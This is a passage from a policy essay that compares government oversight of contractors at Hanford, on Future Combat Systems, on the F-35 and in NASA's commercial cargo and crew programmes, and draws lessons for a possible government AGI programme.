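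The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, which took over from the Army in January 1947. The commission took ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and almost every plant that could produce it. It could hire companies to run those plants. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and set up a joint committee of the House and Senate to oversee the commission.

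This nationalised all of an industry's property, though private firms still did much of the work. It was politically feasible partly because the government had built the industry itself, so there were few private shareholders to compensate. Once companies saw that reactors could generate electricity commercially, Congress changed the law in 1954 to let private firms own reactors.

The joint committee gave Congress a permanent check it had lacked during the war. But the law kept most information about weapons and fissile material secret, so committee members could share little of what they learned with other legislators or the public. Civilian control affected which officials ran the programme, but it did much less to help outsiders judge how well they ran it.

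### Government-owned, contractor-operated

The commission kept the wartime arrangement, which officials call government-owned, contractor-operated. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and pays the costs, while a company or university employs the workforce and manages the site. The University of California, which had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory since 1943, continued to run it.

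DuPont asked Groves to find a replacement as early as September 1945. The Secretary of War pleaded with Carpenter to keep the company at Hanford, but it left in 1946 and General Electric took over. The change did not stop production, because the reactors, patents and land belonged to the government.

In May 1950 the commission asked DuPont to build a new set of reactors at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, wanted full responsibility for design, construction and early operation, and a letter from Truman confirming that national security required the work. DuPont got the job and again refused a profit. It ran the site at cost plus one dollar a year until April 1989, according to Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records*. A supplier the government badly needs can bargain hard over authority and liability even if it seeks no profit.

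The Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's weapons work, still uses this model. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, relies on management and operating contracts at eight sites, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025). A new contractor usually keeps most of the existing workforce, so the government can replace a poor management team without losing the people who know how to do the work.

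### Waste and contamination

In 1943 the parties expected Hanford to produce up to 25 million gallons of radioactive liquid waste for each year of full operation. It was too hazardous to put in the Columbia River or the ground, and nobody had time to develop a way to recover the uranium in it, so they planned to store it indefinitely in cooled, shielded tanks. They also planned to return used cooling water to the river. Calculations suggested that this would be safe, but the parties warned that experiments to confirm it might be inconclusive.

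Postponing these problems made some sense when the government believed it was racing Germany to a bomb, but it went on postponing them through the Cold War. Some of Hanford's tanks leaked into the soil. The plants also put large amounts of radioactive iodine into the air, mostly in the 1940s. People living downwind did not learn this until 1986, when the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of Hanford documents, many of them previously secret. So for about forty years, they could not press for an investigation or protect themselves.

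As of April 2026, the department's Office of Environmental Management expected the remaining cleanup at 15 sites to last until as late as 2100 and cost $641 billion to $840 billion, according to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026). Even the lower figure is about 18 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The ratio shows that the original budget was a poor guide to the industry's eventual cost, but it does not measure a wartime mistake, because most of the waste comes from decades of Cold War production.

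Cost estimates for the most expensive continuing cleanup activities rose by about $75 billion between GAO's 2022 review and its *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Officials said their overall estimates already included these increases, but they could not fully explain them or reconcile the figures at headquarters with those at the sites. GAO also thought the department could save up to $210 billion by setting more of Hanford's less radioactive waste in grout, a cement-like material.

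### Thirty-six years on the high-risk list

GAO keeps a list of federal programmes that are especially vulnerable to waste, fraud and mismanagement. In 1990, it put the Energy Department's contractor management on the first list because the department supervised contractors poorly. In 2009, it narrowed the entry to the cleanup office and the National Nuclear Security Administration, after the department's science office improved. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July letter to the Secretary of Energy, shows the entry still on the list, and GAO confirmed this in August.

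Combined cost overruns on the National Nuclear Security Administration's large construction projects rose from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion in June 2025, and combined delays grew from 9 years to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). The agency has done better on small projects, most of which met their cost targets or were on course to, according to GAO's 2025 *High-Risk Series*.

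The cleanup office had also been improving. It had begun to require sites to find and correct the causes of overruns, and in early 2025 GAO considered it close to leaving the high-risk list. Exchange Monitor's *GAO 2025 high risk update cites progress for DOE nuclear cleanup* (2025) reported that the main remaining weakness was a shortage of staff. The shortage then got much worse. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026) reported that the office went from 1,272 federal employees in fiscal year 2023 to 856 in 2025, leaving 45% of its posts vacant. Its contractors employ more than 25,000 people, or about 29 for each federal employee. The earlier ratio was about 20, if the contractor workforce has stayed the same size. The department has also moved some tasks to the contractors so that work can continue with fewer officials, according to The Spokesman-Review.

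With so few staff, the office relies on contractors to find and report their own failings. In its August 2026 report, GAO examined how three field offices judged these self-monitoring systems. The Hanford and Idaho offices rated their contractors' systems effective without defining "effective" or setting criteria for it. At Hanford, the contractor's own review found that it had improperly closed or poorly documented nearly 40% of a sample of its most serious issues. The Los Alamos office declined to give a rating and listed its concerns. An earlier department review found that four contractors had filed hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements or suggestions, so nobody acted on them in time, if at all.

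Good information seems to help. Of the five projects covered in GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024), the only one ahead of schedule and under budget was also the one where contractors kept consistent, reliable data that officials could use to find problems quickly. Five projects are too few to prove much, and well-run contractors may just keep better records. Still, the pattern fits the wartime experience, when the Army could see what DuPont was doing and had scientists who could interpret it.

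Secrecy probably explains much of why the contamination went uncorrected before the late 1980s. It cannot explain most of the problems that followed, because GAO has published its criticisms of the department since 1990. Publicity lets outsiders identify a failure, but the government still needs enough competent staff to fix it. The government already owns all the sites where these contractors work, and this has not made up for its shortage of competent staff.

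### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

The government was the only possible customer for the plutonium DuPont made at Hanford, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then ruled out a private market. Frontier AI labs sell to millions of customers and earn almost nothing from the government by comparison. To copy the Act, Congress would have to take over or close a commercial industry that investors value in the trillions of dollars, whereas in 1946 it only had to keep plants the government had already paid for.

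The government could still copy part of the Hanford arrangement by building its own data centres, keeping the rights to the model weights and hiring a lab to do the training. It could then hand the data centres and weights to another operator if the first one left. But knowledge at Hanford was divided between DuPont and the University of Chicago, while a frontier lab employs both the researchers who invent its methods and the engineers who apply them. The government would need its own researchers, or a rival lab's, to check the lab's work as the Chicago scientists checked DuPont's. A rival might be reluctant to help, and the first lab would be reluctant to show its work to a rival.

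Some advocates of a new Manhattan Project for AI acknowledge that the work would differ from the original. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI now depends more on refining known methods and securing chips and power than on a secluded group of scientists. If that is right, the closest wartime parallel is Hanford, a vast industrial plant, rather than Los Alamos.

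But Hanford had a defined product, plutonium. The Army could weigh it, test its purity, and calculate how many reactors it needed. An official running an AGI programme would have no equivalent of the 15-kilogram lot. People disagree about what AGI is, and a model can do well on a test without being able to do the job the test stands for. A contractor could truthfully report steady progress for years while the official had no reliable way to tell how much work remained.

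## Future Combat Systems and the F-35: weak oversight of large contractors

The wartime Army could judge DuPont's work because it had its own scientists to ask. In 2003 the Army hired Boeing to help it replace most of its combat vehicles, partly because it lacked the people to manage the job itself. That programme, Future Combat Systems, ended in 2009 before any of its new armoured vehicles reached ordinary units. The F-35 fighter, launched by the Pentagon in 2001, has done much better, and 20 countries now fly it. But the jets will cost more than twice the first estimate to buy, and in 2025 the American ones could fly at least one of their missions only 44% of the time.

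The Pentagon has had trouble controlling Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, even though the company sells mostly to the US government. Providing a large share of a supplier's revenue is therefore not enough to guarantee the buyer control.

### Why the Army hired an integrator

Future Combat Systems consisted of 14 manned and unmanned systems joined by a communications network. The Army meant them to replace vehicles including the Abrams tank and the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009). The Army planned to develop everything at once in about five and a half years, less time than a single weapon usually takes. Software would control an estimated 95% of the systems' performance, and engineers expected to write 63 million lines of it, more than three times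 as much as for the F-35.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) describes an Army that was fairly open about being unable to run Future Combat Systems alone. Its infantry, armour and artillery branches had always developed their own equipment and coordinated badly. Its engineers knew more about tanks than about networks. It was also short of staff, because the Defense Department had cut its civilian workforce by 38% between 1989 and 2002, and many of those who left had worked in acquisition.

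In May 2003 the Army made Boeing its lead systems integrator, a contractor that manages a whole programme, including choosing and supervising other contractors. Boeing brought in Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a technology company, to share the role. Four years later, Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, still called the arrangement "very experimental", according to Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007).

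The integrator had 28 representatives for every one from the Army on the team developing the network, and about 15 for every one on the ground vehicles team, where the Army had more expertise. These figures overstate the Army's share, because it counted people from other contractors among its own representatives.

### What the Army delegated

The Army decided what a brigade equipped with the new systems should be able to do. It then worked with Boeing to set the requirements for each vehicle, sensor and radio. The Army would have set these itself on an ordinary programme. Boeing ran the competitions for the next tier of contractors, though the Army could veto its choices. Boeing also helped lead the testing, recommended how many prototypes to build, and planned later upgrades. Some of the Army's testers worried that they could not test the equipment independently while working so closely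 with the company developing it.

Boeing was also a supplier, and wrote the operating software that every other part of the programme depended on. As integrator, it awarded a separate Boeing unit the subcontract for the software that would show soldiers what was happening on the battlefield.

Working this closely could prevent wasted effort, since a contractor that meets its buyer only every six months may spend those months on work it then has to redo. But officials who share in every decision also become responsible for the results. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, warned in 2004 that Army officials were trying to be both Boeing's teammates and its customers.

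The weight of the vehicles shows the difficulty. The Army had set a limit of 24 tons so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them. At that weight they could not have enough armour, partly because an advanced armour that the Army was developing separately had performed worse than expected. After discussing the problem with Boeing, the Army raised the limit to 29 tons, which meant using the larger C-17. This was probably sensible, but it also meant that soldiers would get a less useful vehicle than the Army had promised, and nobody could hold Boeing responsible.

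The Defense Department objected that the Army's relationship with Boeing was typical of a large weapons contract, and that GAO had confused the Army's requirements with the design specifications a contractor derives from them. GAO adjusted its wording but still considered Boeing's role unusual, because Boeing managed, on the government's behalf, what would normally have been several separate programmes.

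### How immature technology passed review

Pentagon policy in 2003 required a programme to have mature technology before it entered full development. None of the 49 technologies critical to Future Combat Systems was mature. The Pentagon's acquisition chief approved the programme anyway, listed the problems the Army had to resolve, and promised a second decision review 18 months later, which the Pentagon never held. The Army meanwhile followed its own lower standard, which required the technologies to be mature by 2011, more than seven years later than Pentagon policy did.

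The Army first estimated that Future Combat Systems would cost $77.2 billion in 2003 dollars. By 2006 the Pentagon's independent cost analysts estimated $150.5 billion to $162.7 billion, also in 2003 dollars, which was 24% to 43% higher than the Army's estimate at the time. Past experience suggested that independent estimates were usually more accurate, but the Pentagon let the Army keep using its own figures in budget requests.

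The Nunn-McCurdy law should have forced a review of Future Combat Systems. It requires the Secretary of Defense to reassess a programme and certify it to Congress when its cost per unit rises by 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original one. But the Army and the Pentagon attributed nearly all the increase to changes in the programme's scope, which the department did not count. Congress eventually ordered a formal decision on whether to continue the programme, and the Pentagon scheduled it for 2009.

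A shortage of engineers cannot explain why senior officials did not act on the technology assessments and higher cost estimates they had. Future Combat Systems was at the centre of the Army's plans and took up most of its investment budget, so questioning the programme meant questioning the Army's vision of its future.

The problem continued after the programme ended. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the department was still struggling to deliver technology quickly and within budget. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026), the department agreed with GAO's recommendation that it require programmes to start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The department had a similar policy when it approved Future Combat Systems, so the effect of the new requirement will depend largely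 on how readily the department grants exceptions.

### From a flexible agreement to a standard contract

The Army wanted the freedom to design an unusual relationship with Boeing, so it first hired the company under an other transaction agreement, the kind of agreement the Pentagon later used with frontier labs. Members of Congress objected to using such an agreement for a programme this large and risky, and the Secretary of the Army ordered its conversion to a standard contract. The Army and Boeing completed the conversion in March 2006.

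The new contract brought in federal cost accounting standards, procurement integrity rules, and the Truth in Negotiations Act, which requires contractors to give the government accurate cost and pricing data. It also barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for further subcontracts on the programme, which the old agreement had allowed if they took certain precautions, but Boeing kept the software work it already had.

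The standard contract still did not tie payment to a working product. It was a cost-plus contract worth $17.5 billion, with $15.2 billion in costs and a fee of up to $2.3 billion. Boeing had to make its best efforts, and it might earn the whole fee even if the equipment fell short.

About half of Boeing's fee was fixed, and the company had to earn the rest by passing a series of milestones. One milestone worth about $100 million required an updated analysis of how effective the new force would be, but did not specify what the analysis had to show. Boeing received the full amount. The company could earn more than 80% of its total fee by the main design review in 2011, before prototypes had shown whether the system worked. The Army wanted to reward careful planning because some earlier programmes had spent too little on it. But most cost growth in weapons programmes comes after this kind of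 review, when Boeing would have had little fee left to lose.

The fee was also larger than it looked, because Boeing and SAIC would do only about $8.7 billion of the work themselves and pass the rest to other firms. Including the earlier agreement, the possible fee came to $2.7 billion, or roughly 30% of the value of their own work. GAO doubted, however, that any contract could have ensured success in a programme that began with so little knowledge.

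### Cancellation and the limits on integrators

In April 2009 Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, proposed cancelling the vehicles. He thought the designs did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he complained that the fee terms gave the government little leverage over costs. The Pentagon formally ended the programme that June. By then the government had spent roughly $18 billion on it. The Army did carry some of the sensors, robots and network equipment into other programmes.

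Congress had started restricting integrators before the cancellation. A 2006 law barred them, with some exceptions, from having a financial interest in the individual systems they managed. Under a January 2008 law, starting in October 2010, the department could give new integrator contracts on a major system only to companies already doing that job on that system.

These laws dealt with the conflict of interest but not the lack of staff that had led the Army to hire an integrator. In GAO's view, a proposal to use an integrator should serve as a warning that the government may be attempting something it cannot manage. If an agency hired a frontier lab to define AGI, train the models and design the tests, the lab would be doing much of an integrator's work, even without that title in its contract.

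### The F-35: production before testing was complete

In October 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin over Boeing to build one fighter in three versions, for the Air Force, the Navy and the Marine Corps. Production began in 2006. The original development programme finished in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Lockheed Martin therefore built hundreds of jets while engineers were still testing the design.

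Defence officials call the overlap between testing and production "concurrency". It saves years if the design is sound. If a test reveals a fault, the manufacturer has to change the production line, and the military has to modify the jets it already owns or fly them as they are. GAO identified concurrency, together with starting the programme with too little knowledge, as the major cause of the F-35's rising costs and delays. The fleet now includes several configurations of the jet, each with its own maintenance needs and spare parts.

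The Pentagon has since repeated the practice with Block 4, a set of upgrades that depends on a new onboard computer system. It accepted jets with the new computer before the software was ready. In August 2026 the military could still use jets from the previous two years only for training, because the department had not certified the system for combat, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026). The Pentagon has also accepted jets without a radar because a new radar model is late.

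| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to develop and buy the US fleet | $233 billion (2001) | $536.3 billion (2025 data) |
| Total cost over the fleet's lifetime | $2.06 trillion (published 2024) | $1.93 trillion (2025 data) |
| Average lateness of new jets | 61 days (2023) | 238 days (2024) |
| Time able to fly at least one mission | 67% (fiscal 2021) | 44% (fiscal 2025) |
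| Time able to fly all missions | 38% (fiscal 2021) | 25% (fiscal 2025) |
| Cost of Block 4 | $10.6 billion (original) | $16.5 billion (2021 estimate) |
| Completion of Block 4 | 2026 (planned in 2018) | 2031 at the earliest, with fewer features |

The readiness figures come from GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The purchase costs include inflation, so the real increase is smaller. The lifetime cost fell partly because planners now expect to retire the Air Force's version in 2083, five years earlier than they had assumed.

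### Dependence on one prime contractor

After 2001 no other company could build the F-35, so the government could delay orders or buy fewer jets but could not switch to another supplier. In December 2024 the Pentagon signed an $11.8 billion agreement for a new batch. It settled the final terms only the following September, when it also added a second batch. The total came to $24.3 billion for 296 jets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Deal for Lots 18 and 19 Covers Nearly 300 Fighters*. Breaking Defense reported that prices rose by 8.5% to 11.5% over the previous contracts, depending on the version. Inflation accounts for some of the increase, but with only one possible seller, the Pentagon cannot easily tell how much.

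Officials at the programme office told GAO that Lockheed Martin also has a lot of leverage in maintenance negotiations. The office pays the company incentive fees to improve readiness, but in the contracts for 2020 to 2023 it set the targets well below what the military services needed. The contracts also let both sides adjust the measured rates for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance that a service had postponed. These adjustments lifted the company into a higher payment band in 19 of 39 performance periods.

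Over those four years the office paid about $114 million in readiness and supply incentives, compared with the roughly $60 million GAO estimated it would have paid on the unadjusted figures. The adjustments appeared to follow the contract, and it would be unfair to penalise a company for delays the Air Force had caused. But the government paid bonuses for improvement while readiness and supply generally stagnated or got worse.

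For 2024 the F-35 program office lowered its target for one supply measure from 82% to 77%, just above the actual rate of 76% at the end of 2023. Officials said they wanted to keep Lockheed Martin engaged in negotiations over its next contract. The bonus was small, about $3 million on a $1.6 billion contract, but it is odd for a customer to have to pay a supplier to keep negotiating. Incentives for delivering new jets had a similar weakness, since the company could deliver a jet up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

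### The data needed for repairs

Repairing a stealth aircraft requires drawings, tolerances and approved procedures. If only the manufacturer has them, the owner must pay the manufacturer to do the repair or to share them. A buyer gets the best price for this technical data while companies are still competing for the contract, because after that the winner is the only seller.

The Pentagon did not secure enough of this data for the F-35. In 2014 GAO warned that data the government had not planned for might later be unavailable or unaffordable. It recommended a long-term strategy that identified what data the department owned, what it still needed and what that would cost. In 2023, programme officials said the cost of buying data and slow negotiations with suppliers had kept many maintenance improvement projects from starting. In 2025 GAO found that military mechanics could not repair some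 serious corrosion without help from contractors. The department accepted GAO's recommendations each time but had not fully carried out any of them by 2026.

The government also depends on its contractors to know what it owns. It has about 26 million F-35 parts, worth around $31 billion, according to GAO's *F-35 Program*. The parts are held at more than 700 sites, and the Pentagon's record system is not directly connected to the main contractors' systems, according to The Insider's *Пентагон не знает, что стало с более чем 1 млн деталей* (2026). The Pentagon had no electronic record of roughly 17,000 parts worth $1.3 billion. Cook's *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (2026) reported that these may be in repair or in transit, and that contractors typically had their own records of them, though those records may also contain errors.

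Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the F-35 programme, told senators in his opening statement in June 2026 that he was moving maintenance to a "government-managed, data-driven model". His office estimates that reaching its readiness goals will cost $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through fiscal year 2031. GAO thinks the plan is a good start, but the plan does not resolve the dispute over technical data.

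AI systems raise the same problem. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets, even though taxpayers funded its development. An agency that paid for an AGI project and obtained only the model weights could run the model, but might be unable to correct or retrain it without the lab's training code and data. It would have to ask for these before signing the contract, when nobody could be sure which parts it would need.

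### Fewer companies to choose from

Toh and Mullins trace this dependence to a policy change that had begun by the end of the 1970s. The government increasingly outsourced weapons development and let its own technical and managerial capacity shrink, hoping commercial competition would deliver better equipment for less money. After the Cold War, defence budgets fell and the industry consolidated, which reduced competition.

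The Pentagon encouraged this consolidation. In 1993 its leaders invited defence executives to a dinner and told them that the government could no longer support so many companies. According to a 2022 Defense Department review of competition in the industry, the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 in the 1990s to five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Raytheon, now called RTX. The count leaves out newer firms such as SpaceX and Palantir, which win large contracts directly.

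The F-35 contest shows the effect on a single purchase. McDonnell Douglas also wanted to build the fighter, but the Pentagon dropped its design in 1996 and the company merged with Boeing the next year. That left Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and the Pentagon ended the competition for decades when it gave the whole job to one of them.

Defence mergers probably saved some money, since keeping half-empty factories open is expensive. Those savings are easy to see in the first few budgets, but weaker competition leads to higher prices and worse terms years later. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so a government that put all its money into one national project could reduce the field to a single supplier much faster than the defence industry shrank.

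### Why stopping gets harder every year

A contractor usually knows more than its customer about how difficult a project will be. Both the contractor and the officials who want the weapon have reason to be optimistic at the bidding stage. The true cost emerges gradually, and by then officials are deciding whether to continue the programme, not whether to start it.

Suppose officials approve a weapon they think is worth $12 billion because the estimated cost is $10 billion. After they have spent $8 billion, the estimate rises to $18 billion. They would never have approved the project at that price, but they cannot recover the $8 billion, and another $10 billion will now buy something worth $12 billion, so it makes sense to finish. If they had learned the true cost after spending $2 billion, finishing would have required another $16 billion, and they should have stopped. This is why the missing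 18-month review of Future Combat Systems mattered so much. Such a review is most valuable early on, when officials least want to hear bad news.

The budget process adds to the pressure because the department has to secure long-term funding before military leaders fully understand what they need. Programme managers then have an incentive to sign large contracts and commit the money quickly so that nobody moves it elsewhere. Legis1 drew this account from GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026), which concluded that the costliest weapons programmes since 1990 had wasted billions of dollars and often failed to deliver a usable capability.

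Contractors also spread work across many states. Lockheed Martin has long advertised that F-35 suppliers operate in nearly every state, which gives most members of Congress some local jobs to protect. It is hard to prove that jobs decided any particular vote, because legislators can also support a fighter for military reasons. Congress has pushed programmes forward as well as questioning them. It directed the Army to start producing the Future Combat Systems cannon while the technology was still immature, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008).

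Users also come to depend on the product. An air force that retires its old jets as the new ones arrive cannot cancel the new ones without leaving a gap in its fleet. In October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed a framework for at least 850 more F-35s over ten years, in return for at least $7 billion of investment by the company. Congress still has to approve and fund the deal, which would extend the Pentagon's dependence on Lockheed well into the 2030s.

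Future Combat Systems shows that the government can stop a very large programme. Gates cancelled it before the main vehicles entered production. The Army still had its Abrams tanks and Bradleys, and no allied army was waiting for deliveries. Cancelling the F-35 today would be far more disruptive, even if officials judged both contractors equally harshly.

### How much of this poor oversight explains

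Defenders of these programmes can reasonably reply that the work was very difficult. GAO found that development costs had grown by about 28% across 26 completed weapons programmes, so some growth seems normal, and a stealth fighter that can land vertically was always likely to be harder to develop than most weapons.

The Pentagon also changed what it wanted. It set the F-35's requirements in 2000 and later added Block 4 because new threats had emerged. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*, about $19 billion of the latest $51 billion increase in the cost of buying the fleet is for development, mainly of better power and cooling, and $32 billion is for production, including a new radar. Part of the increase pays for a better aircraft than the one in the 2001 estimate of $233 billion, so comparing the two costs directly is somewhat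 unfair to Lockheed Martin.

The services share the blame for poor readiness. They bought aircraft first and put off spending on repair shops and spare parts, and supervision would not have made Lockheed Martin supply parts that nobody had ordered. For fiscal years 2027 to 2031 they had budgeted $38.1 billion to maintain their F-35s, while the programme office thought they needed $50.8 billion.

The strongest argument for the programme is that people want the jet. Manufacturers had built more than 1,345 by August 2026, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Projects 10% Rise in F-35 Program Cost* (2026). American F-35s took part in the strikes on Venezuela in January 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Inspector General Highlights Continuing F-35 Readiness Concerns*. Senator Mark Kelly told a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing that the country had never had a capability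 like it, though he also wanted more accountability. Foreign sales are weaker evidence of good value because, as Cook points out, Western countries other than the United States have no other fighter of its generation to buy.

Technical difficulty and poor oversight are hard to separate, however, because oversight includes deciding how much difficulty to take on at once. The F-35 programme, for example, identified a problem with the aircraft's cooling in 2008. The engineering is difficult, but the Pentagon was also slow to decide what it wanted. In 2023, 15 years later, GAO found that officials were studying possible solutions but had still not fully defined how much power and cooling future upgrades would need. Meanwhile the engines have been working harder than their designers intended, and officials expect the extra wear to add $38 billion to the fleet's lifetime cost.

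Better oversight could have ended Future Combat Systems sooner, or split it into parts the Army could manage, and it could have secured the F-35's repair data while two companies were still competing to build the jet. Both programmes would probably still have been expensive. The rule on mature technology would be much harder to apply to AGI. No lab can show that its methods will produce AGI until a lab has built it, so officials would have to waive the rule to start a programme, as the Pentagon did for the Army in 2003.

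## NASA's commercial cargo and crew programmes: payment for results

In 2006 NASA agreed to help two companies develop spacecraft that could carry supplies to the International Space Station. It promised each company a fixed sum, paid in instalments as the company completed agreed milestones. The companies had to find the rest of the money themselves. One, Rocketplane Kistler, failed within 14 months and cost NASA $32 million. The other, SpaceX, delivered its first cargo in May 2012. Orbital Sciences, which replaced Rocketplane Kistler, did the same in September 2013.

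NASA therefore avoided the open-ended bills of a cost-plus programme such as Future Combat Systems. It later took a similar approach to buying astronaut flights. SpaceX has carried crews since 2020, but Boeing's Starliner capsule has carried astronauts only once, in 2024, and had to return without them.

### An agreement instead of a purchase

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010 and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In 2005 its new administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million over five years for commercial cargo. NASA's lawyers relied on the agency's power to enter "other transactions", which Congress had granted in 1958, long before it gave the Pentagon the same power. According to NASA's own history of the programme, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), the agency could avoid standard procurement rules because it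 was paying to stimulate an industry and was not legally buying anything. It would buy cargo flights later under an ordinary contract.

NASA accepted much less control than it usually had. It told the companies how much cargo they had to be able to deliver each year, but let them choose the size of the spacecraft and the number of flights. The companies owned what they built and kept most of the rights to their designs. NASA also gave up the government's usual right to cancel a contract for its own convenience.

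Outside scrutiny was weaker too. When a losing bidder complained in 2006, GAO decided that it had no authority to review the award, only whether NASA had been right to use this kind of agreement.

### Paying by milestone

NASA chose SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler from 21 proposals, and offered SpaceX up to $278 million and Kistler up to $207 million. Each company negotiated its own milestones, roughly one every three months, each with a payment and a test of success. The early ones covered fundraising and design reviews, and the later ones engine tests and flights. Griffin compared this to paying a builder when the foundation, the frame and the roof are finished. If a milestone cost more than expected, the company paid the difference.

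NASA hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, to help judge the companies' finances. He told NASA's engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical ability, and Rocketplane Kistler's failure soon supported his view. The company had an advanced design for a reusable rocket and completed its first technical milestones on time. But it had to raise $500 million by May 2007, and even after an extension it had raised only $300 million by July. NASA ended the agreement that October and opened a new competition four days later. Orbital signed an agreement worth $170 million the following February.

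Rocketplane Kistler blamed NASA for refusing to promise to buy flights, which left investors with no assured customer. The company was also trying to raise money as the American mortgage crisis began. The programme's manager, Alan Lindenmoyer, later accepted that NASA should not expect companies to raise private money unless it would commit to buying the service. But NASA had known that finance was the company's main weakness, and had scheduled the fundraising milestones early so that it could withdraw before spending much. As a result, it lost only about 15% of the money it had promised.

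### Where the fixed price gave way

SpaceX finished about two and a half years late. NASA had expected delays, since a new rocket usually takes at least 27 months longer than its makers first predict. But while it waited, NASA came to depend on the cargo companies, which according to Hackler had become "too important to fail" by 2011. The Shuttle was about to retire, and in 2010 President Obama had moved to cancel the spacecraft NASA was developing itself.

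Congress added $300 million to the programme. NASA used most of it to fund another $118 million of milestones for each company, mainly tests to reduce the risk of failure. SpaceX had proposed several of these tests at the start, but NASA could not afford them then. The extra money therefore paid for useful work, but it also increased SpaceX's original award by 42% and Orbital's by 69%.

In December 2008, before either company had flown a cargo spacecraft, NASA had also signed contracts for regular deliveries. Officials would have preferred to wait, but the companies needed more than two years to prepare a flight after signing, and waiting might have left the station short of supplies. SpaceX agreed to carry 20 tonnes for $1.6 billion and Orbital the same amount for $1.9 billion.

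The House Science Committee (2011) noted that by May 2011 NASA had spent over $1.25 billion on commercial cargo, including more than $466 million for future deliveries, without a demonstration flight to the station. NASA found it harder to insist on results before payment as its need for the service grew, and a government that believed it was in a race to build AGI would probably find it harder still.

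### What Falcon 9 might have cost

NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital $288 million for development. By Hackler's figures, SpaceX contributed about $454 million of its own and Orbital about $590 million. The companies could hope to recover some of their contributions through the prices of later flights, so taxpayers may also have paid part of the private share.

NASA also estimated what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost under other arrangements. Its *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives two pairs of figures in 2010 dollars. The first pair assumed a cost-plus contract and one test rocket, and came to $3.98 billion with NASA's traditional methods and $1.70 billion with more commercial ones. Staff then visited SpaceX and found, among other things, that it was using more existing hardware than they had assumed. Their revised estimates covered two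 test rockets and compared a cost-plus contract with a fixed-price one.

| Part of the revised estimate | Fixed price | Cost-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, building and integrating the rocket | $443 million | $900 million |
| Contractor's fee | left out | $104 million |
| Programme support | left out | $94 million |
| Reserve for unexpected costs | left out | $285 million |
| Total | $443 million | $1,383 million |

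About half the gap between the totals comes from items the estimators left out of the fixed-price version. The other half depends on their assumptions that the fixed-price project would have no NASA oversight, stable requirements and an efficient team, and that the cost-plus project would have the opposite. The fixed-price assumptions may describe SpaceX fairly, but the model is not evidence that the type of contract made SpaceX efficient.

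SpaceX spent about $400 million developing and demonstrating the rocket. Hackler compares this with the highest estimate and says the cost was up to ten times less than projected. The revised cost-plus estimate, which is a fairer comparison, is about three and a half times the actual cost. NASA did not study in detail why the cost was lower. SpaceX credited its small workforce and its practice of making parts itself, which avoided subcontractors' overheads and profits. A less efficient company could have gone bankrupt under the same agreement.

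### Boeing and SpaceX compete to carry astronauts

NASA used similar milestone agreements to start developing crewed spacecraft, but decided it needed standard procurement contracts to make sure the spacecraft were safe. In September 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Each company had to finish its spacecraft, have NASA certify it, and then fly up to six missions. According to AIP, NASA compared the service to a taxi ride, although its own engineers would have to approve the spacecraft.

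SpaceX flew its first astronauts in 2020 and had nearly completed its twelfth regular mission for NASA by late September 2026. Boeing's record is much worse, according to *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*. On Starliner's first test flight, in 2019, a timing fault left the capsule in the wrong orbit. On the second, in 2022, two thrusters failed before it reached the space station. In June 2024 Starliner carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a planned ten-day trip. On the way, the capsule leaked helium and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed. NASA brought it back empty, and the astronauts returned in SpaceX's Dragon after 286 days.

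Because the price was fixed, Boeing bore most of the overrun, and by early 2025 it had reported losses of about $2 billion on Starliner. NASA will pay some of the extra cost, about $359 million for repairs and for certifying a new rocket to launch the capsule, according to WUSF's *NASA and Boeing committed to Starliner astronaut missions after capsule fixes* (2026). It has also gone more than six years without the second supplier it wanted.

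### What investigators found about NASA

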